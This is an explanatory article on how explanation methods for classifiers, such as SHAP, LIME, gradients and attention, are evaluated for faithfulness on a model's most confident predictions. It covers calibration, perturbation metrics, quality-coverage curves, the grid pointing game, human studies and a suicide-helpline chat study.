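# Evaluating explanations on a model's most confident predictions

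## Model confidence, explanations and faithfulness

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers output a probability for every category, and the highest probability serves as the model's confidence in its answer. The reasons for the answer are harder to find, because a neural network produces it through a very large number of calculations with no obvious meaning. Explanation methods are meant to supply these reasons, for instance by marking the words that mattered most. Among researchers who check whether such explanations are right, some score a method only on a model's most confident predictions, and others test whether an explanation reveals the model's confidence.

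The sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" is enough to introduce most of the ideas involved. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanation methods, gave this sentence to a sentiment classifier. The classifier returned a probability of 0.922 for "positive", 0.064 for "neutral" and 0.014 for "negative". It missed the joke, in other words, and was 92% confident. Attanasio and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on the prediction, each of which gives every word a score for its influence on the "positive" output. Software usually displays such scores as a heatmap, with a darker colour for a larger score. In numbers, three of the six heatmaps look like this:

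| Word | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great (first use) | 0.35 | -0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | -0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | -0.01 | 0.04 |
| great (second use) | 0.35 | -0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

SHAP attributed the prediction to the two uses of "great" and none of it to "nap". LIME scored both uses of "great" as evidence against the prediction and "nap" as the strongest evidence for it. Anyone trying to repair the classifier would reach opposite conclusions from the two explanations.

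### Measuring confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence usually means the largest of these probabilities, $\max_k p_k$. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. For the nap sentence, the three probabilities above mean that the "positive" logit was about 2.67 higher than the "neutral" logit and 4.21 higher than the "negative" one. Adding another 2 to the "positive" logit would raise the confidence only from 0.922 to 0.989, an effect known as saturation.

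There are other ways to turn the same probabilities into a measure of confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses the margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest (0.86 for the nap sentence). *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a paper on music retrieval, includes entropy among its comparisons:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy takes every class into account, and a low value means high confidence. The nap sentence has an entropy of 0.31, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split. With two classes, all three measures rank predictions in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. For example, a prediction with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has the same highest probability as one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The second is more confident judged by its larger margin, but the first is more confident judged by its lower entropy.

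A language model can also state its confidence in words or as a number, which is often the only option when a company sells access to a model without revealing its probabilities. Stated confidence can differ considerably from those probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their belief in their own answers from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, the question-by-question correlation between that rating and the probability of the chosen answer averaged only 0.135. Part of the problem is that the ratings bunch together. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the model Qwen3-32B stated just eight distinct values across a whole dataset of film-review sentences,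 and that more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. This leaves few possible thresholds for separating confident answers from unconfident ones. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers brought accuracy on the rest to 97.9%, but reaching 98% required discarding 39.7%, because no threshold lies in between.

### Calibration

A confidence of 0.8 ought to mean something about how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. To measure the departure from this ideal, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error:

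$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.80 and gets 80 right, then makes 100 at 0.95 and gets 85 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the lower bin and 0.10 in the upper one, so the average calibration error is 0.05, all of it from the model's most confident predictions.

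Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident, while small older ones had been well calibrated. That finding no longer applies to neural networks in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. In language models, calibration depends heavily on the stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration error on a multiple-choice exam, using the probabilities of all four options rather than only the chosen one. The error was 0.040 for the base version of Qwen3 30B and 0.137 for the version tuned to follow instructions and prompted in chat format, although the tuned version was slightly more accurate.

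Stated confidence also has calibration problems. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 leading models by the squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Five scored worse than a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always reports 25%.

A poorly calibrated model's confidence can still help identify its more reliable answers. A model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.99, and 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.90, is badly overconfident, but its more confident answers are still more accurate. Selecting the most confident tenth of predictions depends only on how the confidence scores rank them.

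### Attributing a prediction to its input

The heatmaps above are feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and a gradient method calculates how much a tiny change in those numbers would change $f_c(x)$, the model's output for class $c$ on input $x$. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the size of the gradient measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own numbers estimates the contribution of the word actually present. Another variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path from a blank or neutral input, called the baseline, to the real one.

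Occlusion is a cruder method that erases one part of the input at a time and records the change in the model's output, $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$, so a sentence of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs of the model. LIME also alters the input, but it does so many times and then fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $d$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. Imagine adding the parts one by one in random order. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in output at the moment it arrives:

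$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all parts. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ subsets, so practical tools such as SHAP usually approximate it.

These methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. If zero stands for an absent feature, each feature has a Shapley value of one half, because the product is zero unless both are present. Occlusion would give each a score of 1, since removing either one makes the product zero. Integrated gradients also gives one half each when the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 when the baseline is $(1, 0)$. The function and the prediction are the same throughout, but the scores differ because they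 depend on the baseline and on which other features are present when each feature's effect is measured.

Attention weights are a different sort of object, because the model itself computes them on the way to its answer. Suppose a network has turned the words of a sentence into internal representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. An attention layer computes a relevance score $e_i$ for each, passes the scores through a softmax, and takes a weighted average:

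$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

The later layers work from $c$. The weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative and sum to one, and there is one per word, so they are easy to display as a heatmap. Bastings and Filippova object to reading the weights as a heatmap over the words, because the weights describe a single step in the computation, and by that step each $h_i$ may already have mixed in information from neighbouring words. A large weight on the representation at "nap" therefore does not have to mean that the word "nap" mattered. Researchers have disputed since 2019 how much attention weights explain.

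### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that evaluations of explanations often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending needs a faithful explanation. A convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

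One hypothetical explanation system in the literature highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking heatmaps, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. This matters for any test that links explanations to confidence, because a heatmap can help users judge whether to believe a prediction without showing how the model made it.

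Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people can tell whether a reason is good but not whether the model used it.

### Perturbation measures

Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the input and measure how the output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two measures that are still in wide use. It is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which human annotators marked the supporting evidence. Let $r$ be a rationale, the part of the input given as the reason for the prediction, and let $p_c$ be the probability the model assigns to the class it originally predicted.

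$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls after deleting the rationale from the input. A high score is good, because confidence should fall if the model relied on those words. Sufficiency measures how much confidence falls when only the rationale is kept. Here, despite the misleading name, a low score is good, because confidence should hold up if those words were enough.

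Both formulas need a definite set of words, whereas an attribution gives only a ranking. The usual solution is to take the top-ranked words in growing sets $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_L$, starting from the empty set, and average the results. This is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

The version for sufficiency replaces $x \setminus r_k$ with $r_k$. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads). *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies the measures to language models, uses 10 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points. Attanasio and colleagues go up to 100%, after dropping tokens with negative scores. Figures from studies with different steps are not comparable.

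On the nap sentence, SHAP scored 0.41 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, while LIME scored 0.01 and 0.53. Removing the words that SHAP ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by nearly half on average, while removing LIME's top words barely changed it. So the SHAP heatmap is probably the better account of this prediction, and it shows a crude model that reacts to "great" whatever the context.

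ERASER also includes a case where the more plausible explanations were less faithful. On its film reviews, attention weights matched the human annotations better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement where random scores get 0.259. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Attention matched the annotations better on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven.

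A known weakness of these measures is that a sentence with its key words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Bastings and Filippova warn that confidence can drop for that reason alone, whether or not the removed words were important.

Nor do the measures always agree with each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four input features and compare two rationales for the same prediction. With their scores rescaled to probabilities, the model starts from a confidence of 1, and the results are:

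| Rationale | Confidence with only these features | Sufficiency (low is good) | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 are the more faithful rationale when measured by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 are when measured by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong. A rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on certain features or that those features are enough to support it. A result about faithfulness is therefore incomplete without the criterion used, and a finding that explanations improve on some group of predictions could hold under one criterion and fail under another.

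Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be faithful everywhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or regions of the input space. Confident predictions are an obvious region to test, to see whether explanations are more faithful there. A separate question is whether a reader can tell how confident the model was from the explanation alone, for example from the heatmap for the nap sentence without the 0.922.

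## How explanations are evaluated on the most confident predictions

Researchers who restrict an evaluation to confident predictions rarely give the practice a name, and it often takes up no more than a sentence of a methods section. The details vary from study to study, but a complete version for one model and one explanation method has seven steps:

1. Run the model on a test set and record its confidence in each prediction.
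2. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
3. Keep either a fixed fraction, such as the top 10%, or every prediction above a threshold, such as 0.9.
4. Drop the wrong predictions, if the evaluation concerns only correct ones.
5. Explain each remaining prediction and score the explanation, for example by comprehensiveness.
6. Score random explanations of the same predictions in the same way.
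7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on the full test set.

The last two steps are needed to interpret the result. Without a score for the full set, a good score on confident predictions does not show that confidence made a difference. If the score is better than on the full set, the reason may still be only that confident predictions tend to come from inputs that are easy to explain, in which case random explanations should improve as well.

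### Choosing the subset

Keeping a fixed fraction of predictions gives the same number for every model, but the confidence at the cutoff varies. The top tenth might start at 0.999 for one model and 0.70 for another. With a confidence threshold, the number of predictions varies instead, so a cutoff of 0.9 could keep most of an overconfident model's predictions and almost none of a less confident one's. The same threshold is also stricter on some tasks than on others, because the highest class probability cannot fall below 0.5 with two classes but can fall to 0.33 with three. A fraction is usually better for comparing models, but a threshold makes sense when the application already uses one, as when a hospital sends every case below 0.9 to a doctor. Evaluators should fix the cutoff before looking at the explanation scores, because otherwise they could easily pick the one that gives the best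 result.

Ranking all predictions together by confidence can fill the subset with a single class. If a spam filter is most confident about spam, the top tenth of its predictions may contain no ordinary emails, and the evaluation will measure only how well the method explains spam. Taking the top tenth of each predicted class avoids this but includes some less confident predictions.

Different explanation methods applied to one model can all explain the same predictions, but comparing explanations across models is harder. If each model is tested on its own most confident predictions, the inputs differ and may not be equally difficult. If the models share a set of inputs, some may be unsure about them. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a shared set to compare ordinary language models with versions modified to be easier to explain. One of its tests used texts that the ordinary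 model classified correctly with at least 75% confidence, then reused them for the modified model, which may be less confident about them.

Dropping wrong predictions requires knowing the right answers, which users of a model normally don't. It also removes confident mistakes. The misread nap sentence, for example, would pass a threshold of 0.9 and then be dropped at step 4, although someone trying to repair the classifier would want that prediction explained. Dropping errors makes sense when the test only works if the model has recognised the input, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to find out how far users can trust the explanations they see.

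### Explanation quality and coverage

Any single cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to see the result at every cutoff. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, has a standard way of doing this. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, pair a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$. In the simplest case, $g(x)$ is 1 if the classifier answers on input $x$ and 0 if it declines. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk is the average loss on those inputs:

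$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate among the answers given. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this curve to describe the full performance of a selective classifier.

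Replacing the loss with a score for the explanation gives an analogous curve. Sort $n$ predictions by falling confidence and let $q_{(i)}$ be the quality of the explanation for the $i$-th. The average quality at coverage $k/n$ is

$$Q(k/n) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_{(i)}$$

At full coverage, this is the ordinary average over the test set. The curve rises as coverage shrinks if explanations score better on confident predictions, and stays roughly flat if their quality is unrelated to confidence.

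An evaluator can use the curve to measure either how good explanations are on the most confident 20% of predictions, or how many predictions can be kept before average explanation quality drops below a required level. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction between minimising risk at a fixed coverage and maximising coverage at a fixed level of acceptable risk.

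The quality-coverage curve is not an established benchmark, but *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) plots a similar curve of explanation error against coverage. The paper studies fast explainers, which produce attributions in a single step after learning to imitate slow but accurate methods. Its curves order inputs by uncertainty about the explanation, whereas the procedure above uses the model's confidence in its prediction. The paper measures this uncertainty in two ways. One is to train 20 copies of the fast explainer with different random seeds and check how much their attributions disagree. The other is to train a network to predict the explanation error directly.

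This ordering worked well. On a dataset for predicting people's income, the average squared error was 0.014 over all inputs and below 0.003 on the half with the lowest uncertainty. On restaurant reviews, it fell from 0.11 to below 0.07. The error is the distance from the slow method's attributions, so a low value shows close imitation but doesn't establish that the slow method was faithful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also plot an oracle, which sorts inputs by their actual error and so marks the best result any ordering could achieve. A model's confidence is only one way to order inputs, and an oracle curve shows how much better another ordering might do.

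### A worked example

Suppose a test set has ten predictions, and for each one an evaluator scores the attention weights and a random explanation on a scale from 0 to 1. The table adds the predictions one at a time, from most to least confident. All the numbers are invented, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Coverage | Attention score of added prediction | Random score of added prediction | Average, attention | Average, random | Gap |
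| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
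| 100% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Going from the full set to the top two predictions raises the average for attention by 0.18, from 0.57 to 0.75. The average for random explanations rises by 0.16, from 0.34 to 0.50, so nearly all of attention's gain comes from easier inputs, not from attention explaining confident predictions better. These inputs might, for instance, be short reviews in which almost every word supports the same prediction, so that even a random choice of words includes some of the evidence.

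The choice of cutoff also matters. With the top three predictions instead of the top two, attention's lead over random explanations is 0.33, compared with 0.23 on the full set, and the evaluator might report a real improvement. A single prediction with a score of 0.9 accounts for the difference. Ten predictions are far too few for a real study, but a top-confidence subset of a large test set can also be small, so its scores need error bars.

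Subtracting the random score is the simplest way to adjust for easier inputs, but there are others. Attention's advantage shrinks if measured as a ratio, from 1.7 times the score of random explanations on the full set to 1.5 times on the top two. It grows from 0.35 to 0.50 if measured as a share of the distance between the random score and a perfect score of 1. No correction is obviously the right one, so I would report both raw averages and let readers choose how to compare them.

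An oracle would have picked the predictions with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85, while two predictions picked at random would average 0.57. Sorting by confidence gives an average of 0.75, which is closer to the oracle's than to the random one, but it mostly selects inputs on which any explanation would do well.

### Confident images in a grid

Some evaluators use the confidence filter to build inputs for which they know roughly where the evidence should be. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced such a test for image classifiers, which later work calls the grid pointing game. They placed nine images from nine different classes in a three-by-three grid, gave the grid to the classifier as one picture, and asked each attribution method to explain the output for one of the classes. A good explanation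 should point to the image of that class. If $A_c^+(p)$ is the positive attribution that pixel $p$ receives for class $c$, and $I_c$ is the image of that class, the score is

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in I_c} A_c^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A_c^+(p)}$$

where the lower sum runs over the whole grid. The score is 1 if all the positive attribution falls on the right image. Spreading it evenly over an $n \times n$ grid gives $1/n^2$, or 0.11 for nine images. In a grid of four, a method that puts 6 units of positive attribution on the right image, 2 on one of its neighbours and 1 on each of the others scores 0.6, against 0.25 for an even spread.

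The test needs images that the model can recognise, because there is no reason to expect an attribution method to find evidence in an image that the model cannot classify correctly on its own. Böhle and colleagues therefore chose the images with the highest model scores for the true class, 500 from one dataset and 250 from another. This selects for both confidence and correctness. They note that it favours no attribution method, since every method explains the same model on the same images.

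Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of four images. For each model, they kept only images that it classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, and they generated 2,000 attributions per method. The filter is meant to ensure that each image contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others, but Rao and colleagues show that this can fail when classes share simple visual features. One of their grids includes two images of different species of dog. The model classifies both correctly on their own, but in the grid, the dog at the lower right affects the output for the class of the dog at the upper left. The score penalises an attribution method for highlighting the lower-right dog, even though the model used it.

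A stricter threshold would not necessarily help, because confidence depends on the gaps between the logits. A picture of one dog can contain plenty of evidence for another breed and still get a confidence of 0.99 if the evidence for its own breed is much stronger. The filter also applies to the separate images. The grid is a new input with four classes, and the model may not be confident about any of them.

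To remove the ambiguity, Rao and colleagues built a disconnected version of the grid, in which the network processes each image separately and gives each its own output layer. No image can then influence the output for another, so any attribution that lands on the wrong image must be an error. Gradient methods applied to the input pixels did poorly on the ordinary grid, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right image as inside it. They were nearly perfect on the disconnected grid, because the gradient for a disconnected image is zero. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's internal activations, did well on the ordinary grid when applied to the last layer before classification. It did worse on the disconnected grid, where the same class appeared twice, because it highlighted both copies although only one could have affected the output.

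The disconnected grid cannot show whether an attribution within the right image is correct. Scores on the ordinary grid also remain hard to interpret, because Rao and colleagues found that many attributions that appeared to fail there highlighted features the model may have used. They repeated the experiments on deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), with the same 0.99 filter, and saw the same trends.

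Wang and colleagues adapted the game to text by joining passages from different classes, such as a sports story and a technology story. They cut the passages to a fixed length before applying their 75% filter, which is sensible because cutting a text can remove the evidence that made the model confident. On news stories with an ordinary BERT model, a sampling method for Shapley values put 83% of the positive attribution on the right passage. Multiplying gradients by the input put 45% there, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Attention weights, which are the same whichever class is being explained, scored exactly 50%.

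### Readers judging confident and unconfident texts

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) gave people one task with confident predictions and another with unconfident ones. One classifier labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and a second sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

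The high-confidence task used texts on which the classifier's confidence exceeded 0.9, partly to avoid explanations that were unclear because the text was ambiguous. Participants saw only the three words or phrases that an explanation method ranked highest and guessed the class of the hidden text. If the participant was sure, the method gained 1 point when the guess matched the classifier's prediction and lost 1 point when it did not. If the participant was unsure, the gain or loss was 0.5 points, and "no preference" counted as zero. The table gives the average scores for seven of the nine methods. LRP passes the model's output back through the network layer by layer to find the words responsible, and the decision trees are simpler models that imitate the classifier.

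| Method | Reviews, prediction right | Reviews, prediction wrong | Abstracts, prediction right | Abstracts, prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME (words) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM for text (phrases) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| LRP (phrases) | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LRP (words) | 0.26 | -0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
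| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

LIME did best overall and did almost as well on wrong predictions as on right ones. LRP on reviews was useful only when the classifier was right. If Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had dropped the wrong predictions, as many confidence filters do, they would have missed this difference. On the abstracts, single words chosen by LRP easily beat the random-word baseline but lost to the random-phrase baseline, because a phrase gives the reader more information. A random baseline is therefore a fair comparison only if it has the same format as the real explanation.

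The low-confidence task used texts that the classifier labeled with confidence below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and the top three pieces of evidence for and against the prediction. They then guessed the true class, with no option to answer "no preference". Average scores ranged from -0.11 to 0.17. On reviews, even random words scored 0.53 when the classifier was right and -0.43 when it was wrong, while decision trees, the best method, scored 0.60 and -0.40. So most participants probably followed the displayed prediction regardless of the explanation.

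LIME's average on reviews was 0.69 in the high-confidence task and 0.02 in the low-confidence one. This drop does not measure the effect of confidence, because participants guessed the classifier's answer in the first task and the true answer in the second, and they saw different information. To isolate confidence, a study would need to ask the same question about both groups of texts. The high-confidence task also rewards explanations that highlight words people associate with a class, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

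### Suicide-prevention chats

Researchers also apply the confidence filter when they use explanations to learn about the world. *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) studies which counsellor messages helped people who contacted a Dutch suicide-prevention helpline. Help seekers rated themselves on factors such as hopelessness before and after the chat. The researchers built a model to predict from the conversation whether these ratings had improved, and it was right on 68.3% of the 903 test chats.

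The model's output ran from 0 for "not improved" to 1 for "improved". Salmi and colleagues drew explanations only from chats that the model had classified correctly with an output below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the output is read as a probability, these are predictions with a confidence above 0.8. They chose the cutoffs after looking at a histogram of the outputs, where correct predictions peaked towards each end. Using both ends guarantees chats from both classes, though not in equal numbers, and the model was slightly more confident about chats without improvement.

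They measured each message's influence by reading its weight in the model's weighted average of the messages, a simplified form of attention. They also removed counsellor messages one at a time and recorded the effect on the model's error, a method they call LIME, although it is closer to occlusion. Two clinical psychologists then labelled the messages whose influence was at least one standard deviation above the mean. In chats without improvement, these messages often ended the conversation early and referred the person elsewhere, apologised for slow replies, or consisted of standard texts. In chats with improvement, they tended to offer praise and encouragement or practical suggestions that fitted the person's situation.

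The filter is understandable here, since there is little to learn about good counselling from predictions that are wrong or close to chance. But it also limits the findings to chats in which the model's patterns fitted the outcome. With an accuracy of 68.3%, at most 617 of the 903 chats could qualify even before the confidence cutoff. The findings would miss advice that helped in less typical conversations.

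The filter also doesn't distinguish causes of a good outcome from signs of one. Salmi and colleagues note that some influential messages may result from something else that went well, such as several in which the counsellor thanked the help seeker for a compliment. People who give compliments at the end of a chat probably feel better already. A confident prediction can therefore be correct and faithfully explained even if the highlighted message didn't help the person.

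## The case that explanations should be more reliable when the model is confident

There are three different reasons to evaluate explanations only on confident predictions, and they are easy to run together:

- Explanations are more faithful on confident predictions.
- The model reasons more consistently on confident predictions, so a bad score there is the fault of the explanation method.
- Comparisons between models are fairer on confident predictions.

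Each could be true without the others. For example, a model might reason consistently whenever it is confident, while LIME misdescribes that reasoning every time. Some researchers also assume that a faithful explanation should reveal how confident the model was, which leads to a different kind of test.

### The argument in four steps

Most of the appeal of confident predictions comes from an argument that goes roughly like this:

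1. A confident model has found strong evidence for its answer.
2. The evidence lies in identifiable parts of the input.
3. A good explanation method will find those parts.
4. So a method that fails on confident predictions fails where its task is easiest.

The argument works well for simple cases, although every step has exceptions. If a classifier is 98% confident that "A superb film" is a positive review, the reason is presumably "superb", and a method that highlights "film" is hard to defend. The conclusion is also modest. Failing an easy test is a bad sign, though passing one is little evidence that the method will do well on harder predictions.

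When one answer is nearly always right, a model can be confident in it without strong evidence from the input. Suppose 99% of the scans used to train a medical classifier came from healthy patients, so the classifier starts from log-odds of 4.6 in favour of "healthy", a confidence of 0.99. Suspicious features in a new scan lower the log-odds to 3.0. The classifier still predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95, although all the evidence in the scan is against that prediction. A faithful attribution would therefore have no positive scores. Comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence after deleting the rationale, cannot be positive either, because deleting the suspicious features makes the classifier more confident. A method that highlighted a healthy-looking region would seem more plausible to a doctor but would be less faithful.

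Models can also do without evidence that people would consider essential. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, deleted the questions from a reading test and found that their model still gave the same answer 64% of the time, mostly with little loss of confidence.

The next problem is redundancy. If a review has ten words of praise and a classifier needs only one of them to predict "positive" with full confidence, deleting any single word changes nothing, so occlusion gives all ten a score of zero. Shapley values give each word one tenth of the credit. Each word is also a sufficient rationale by itself, so two explanation methods could highlight different words and both be right. Real classifiers are less extreme, but long, one-sided texts tend to produce both high confidence and a lot of redundancy, so this problem is probably common among the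 most confident predictions.

Evidence can also come from a combination of parts. Suppose a model checks whether two notes give the same day for a meeting, and each note is equally likely to say Monday or Tuesday. Both say Tuesday, so the model is certain that they agree. Neither word is evidence of agreement without the other. A second model, which simply adds 0.25 to its output for each "Tuesday", reaches the same confidence in a different way:

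| Words the model can see | Output of the matching model | Output of the adding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First "Tuesday" only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second "Tuesday" only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each word has a Shapley value of 0.25 in both models. These values identify the right words but don't show that the first model was certain because the words match. Occlusion does distinguish the models, scoring each word 0.5 in the matching model and 0.25 in the adding model. But a reader who sees only two highlighted words will not learn the reason from either method.

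Finally, an uncertain prediction can be easier to explain than a confident one. Take the review "Superb acting, dreadful plot", and suppose that "superb" adds 3 to the log-odds of a positive review and "dreadful" subtracts 3. The two cancel out, so the classifier's confidence is 0.5. The explanation that two strong cues conflict is clear and faithful. It is also easy to check, since deleting "dreadful" raises the probability of "positive" to 0.95 and deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.05. This prediction should be easier to explain than the one for the review with ten words of praise, where the classifier was certain. However, "I saw this film on a Thursday" might also get a confidence of 0.5, and it contains no cues for an explanation method to identify.

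### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two common sources of low confidence are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, usually because the model saw too few similar examples in training. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, when similar inputs belong to different classes. A review with conflicting cues is closer to the aleatoric kind.

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different responses. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the explanation, because it would describe the model in a region where it has learned little. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they give a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar input that would have received a different answer. They use feature attributions only when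 both kinds of uncertainty are low.

Their experiments support this scheme in part. Counterfactuals were closer to the original input where aleatoric uncertainty was high, but this is almost guaranteed, because regions where classes mix contain nearby examples of other classes. Zhu and colleagues also found that attributions were less stable in these regions. They measured instability as the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ relative to the change in the input, over a small neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$:

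$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A high value is inconvenient for users, who would see different reasons for nearly identical cases. It doesn't show that the attributions are unfaithful, because they should change quickly wherever the model's behaviour does.

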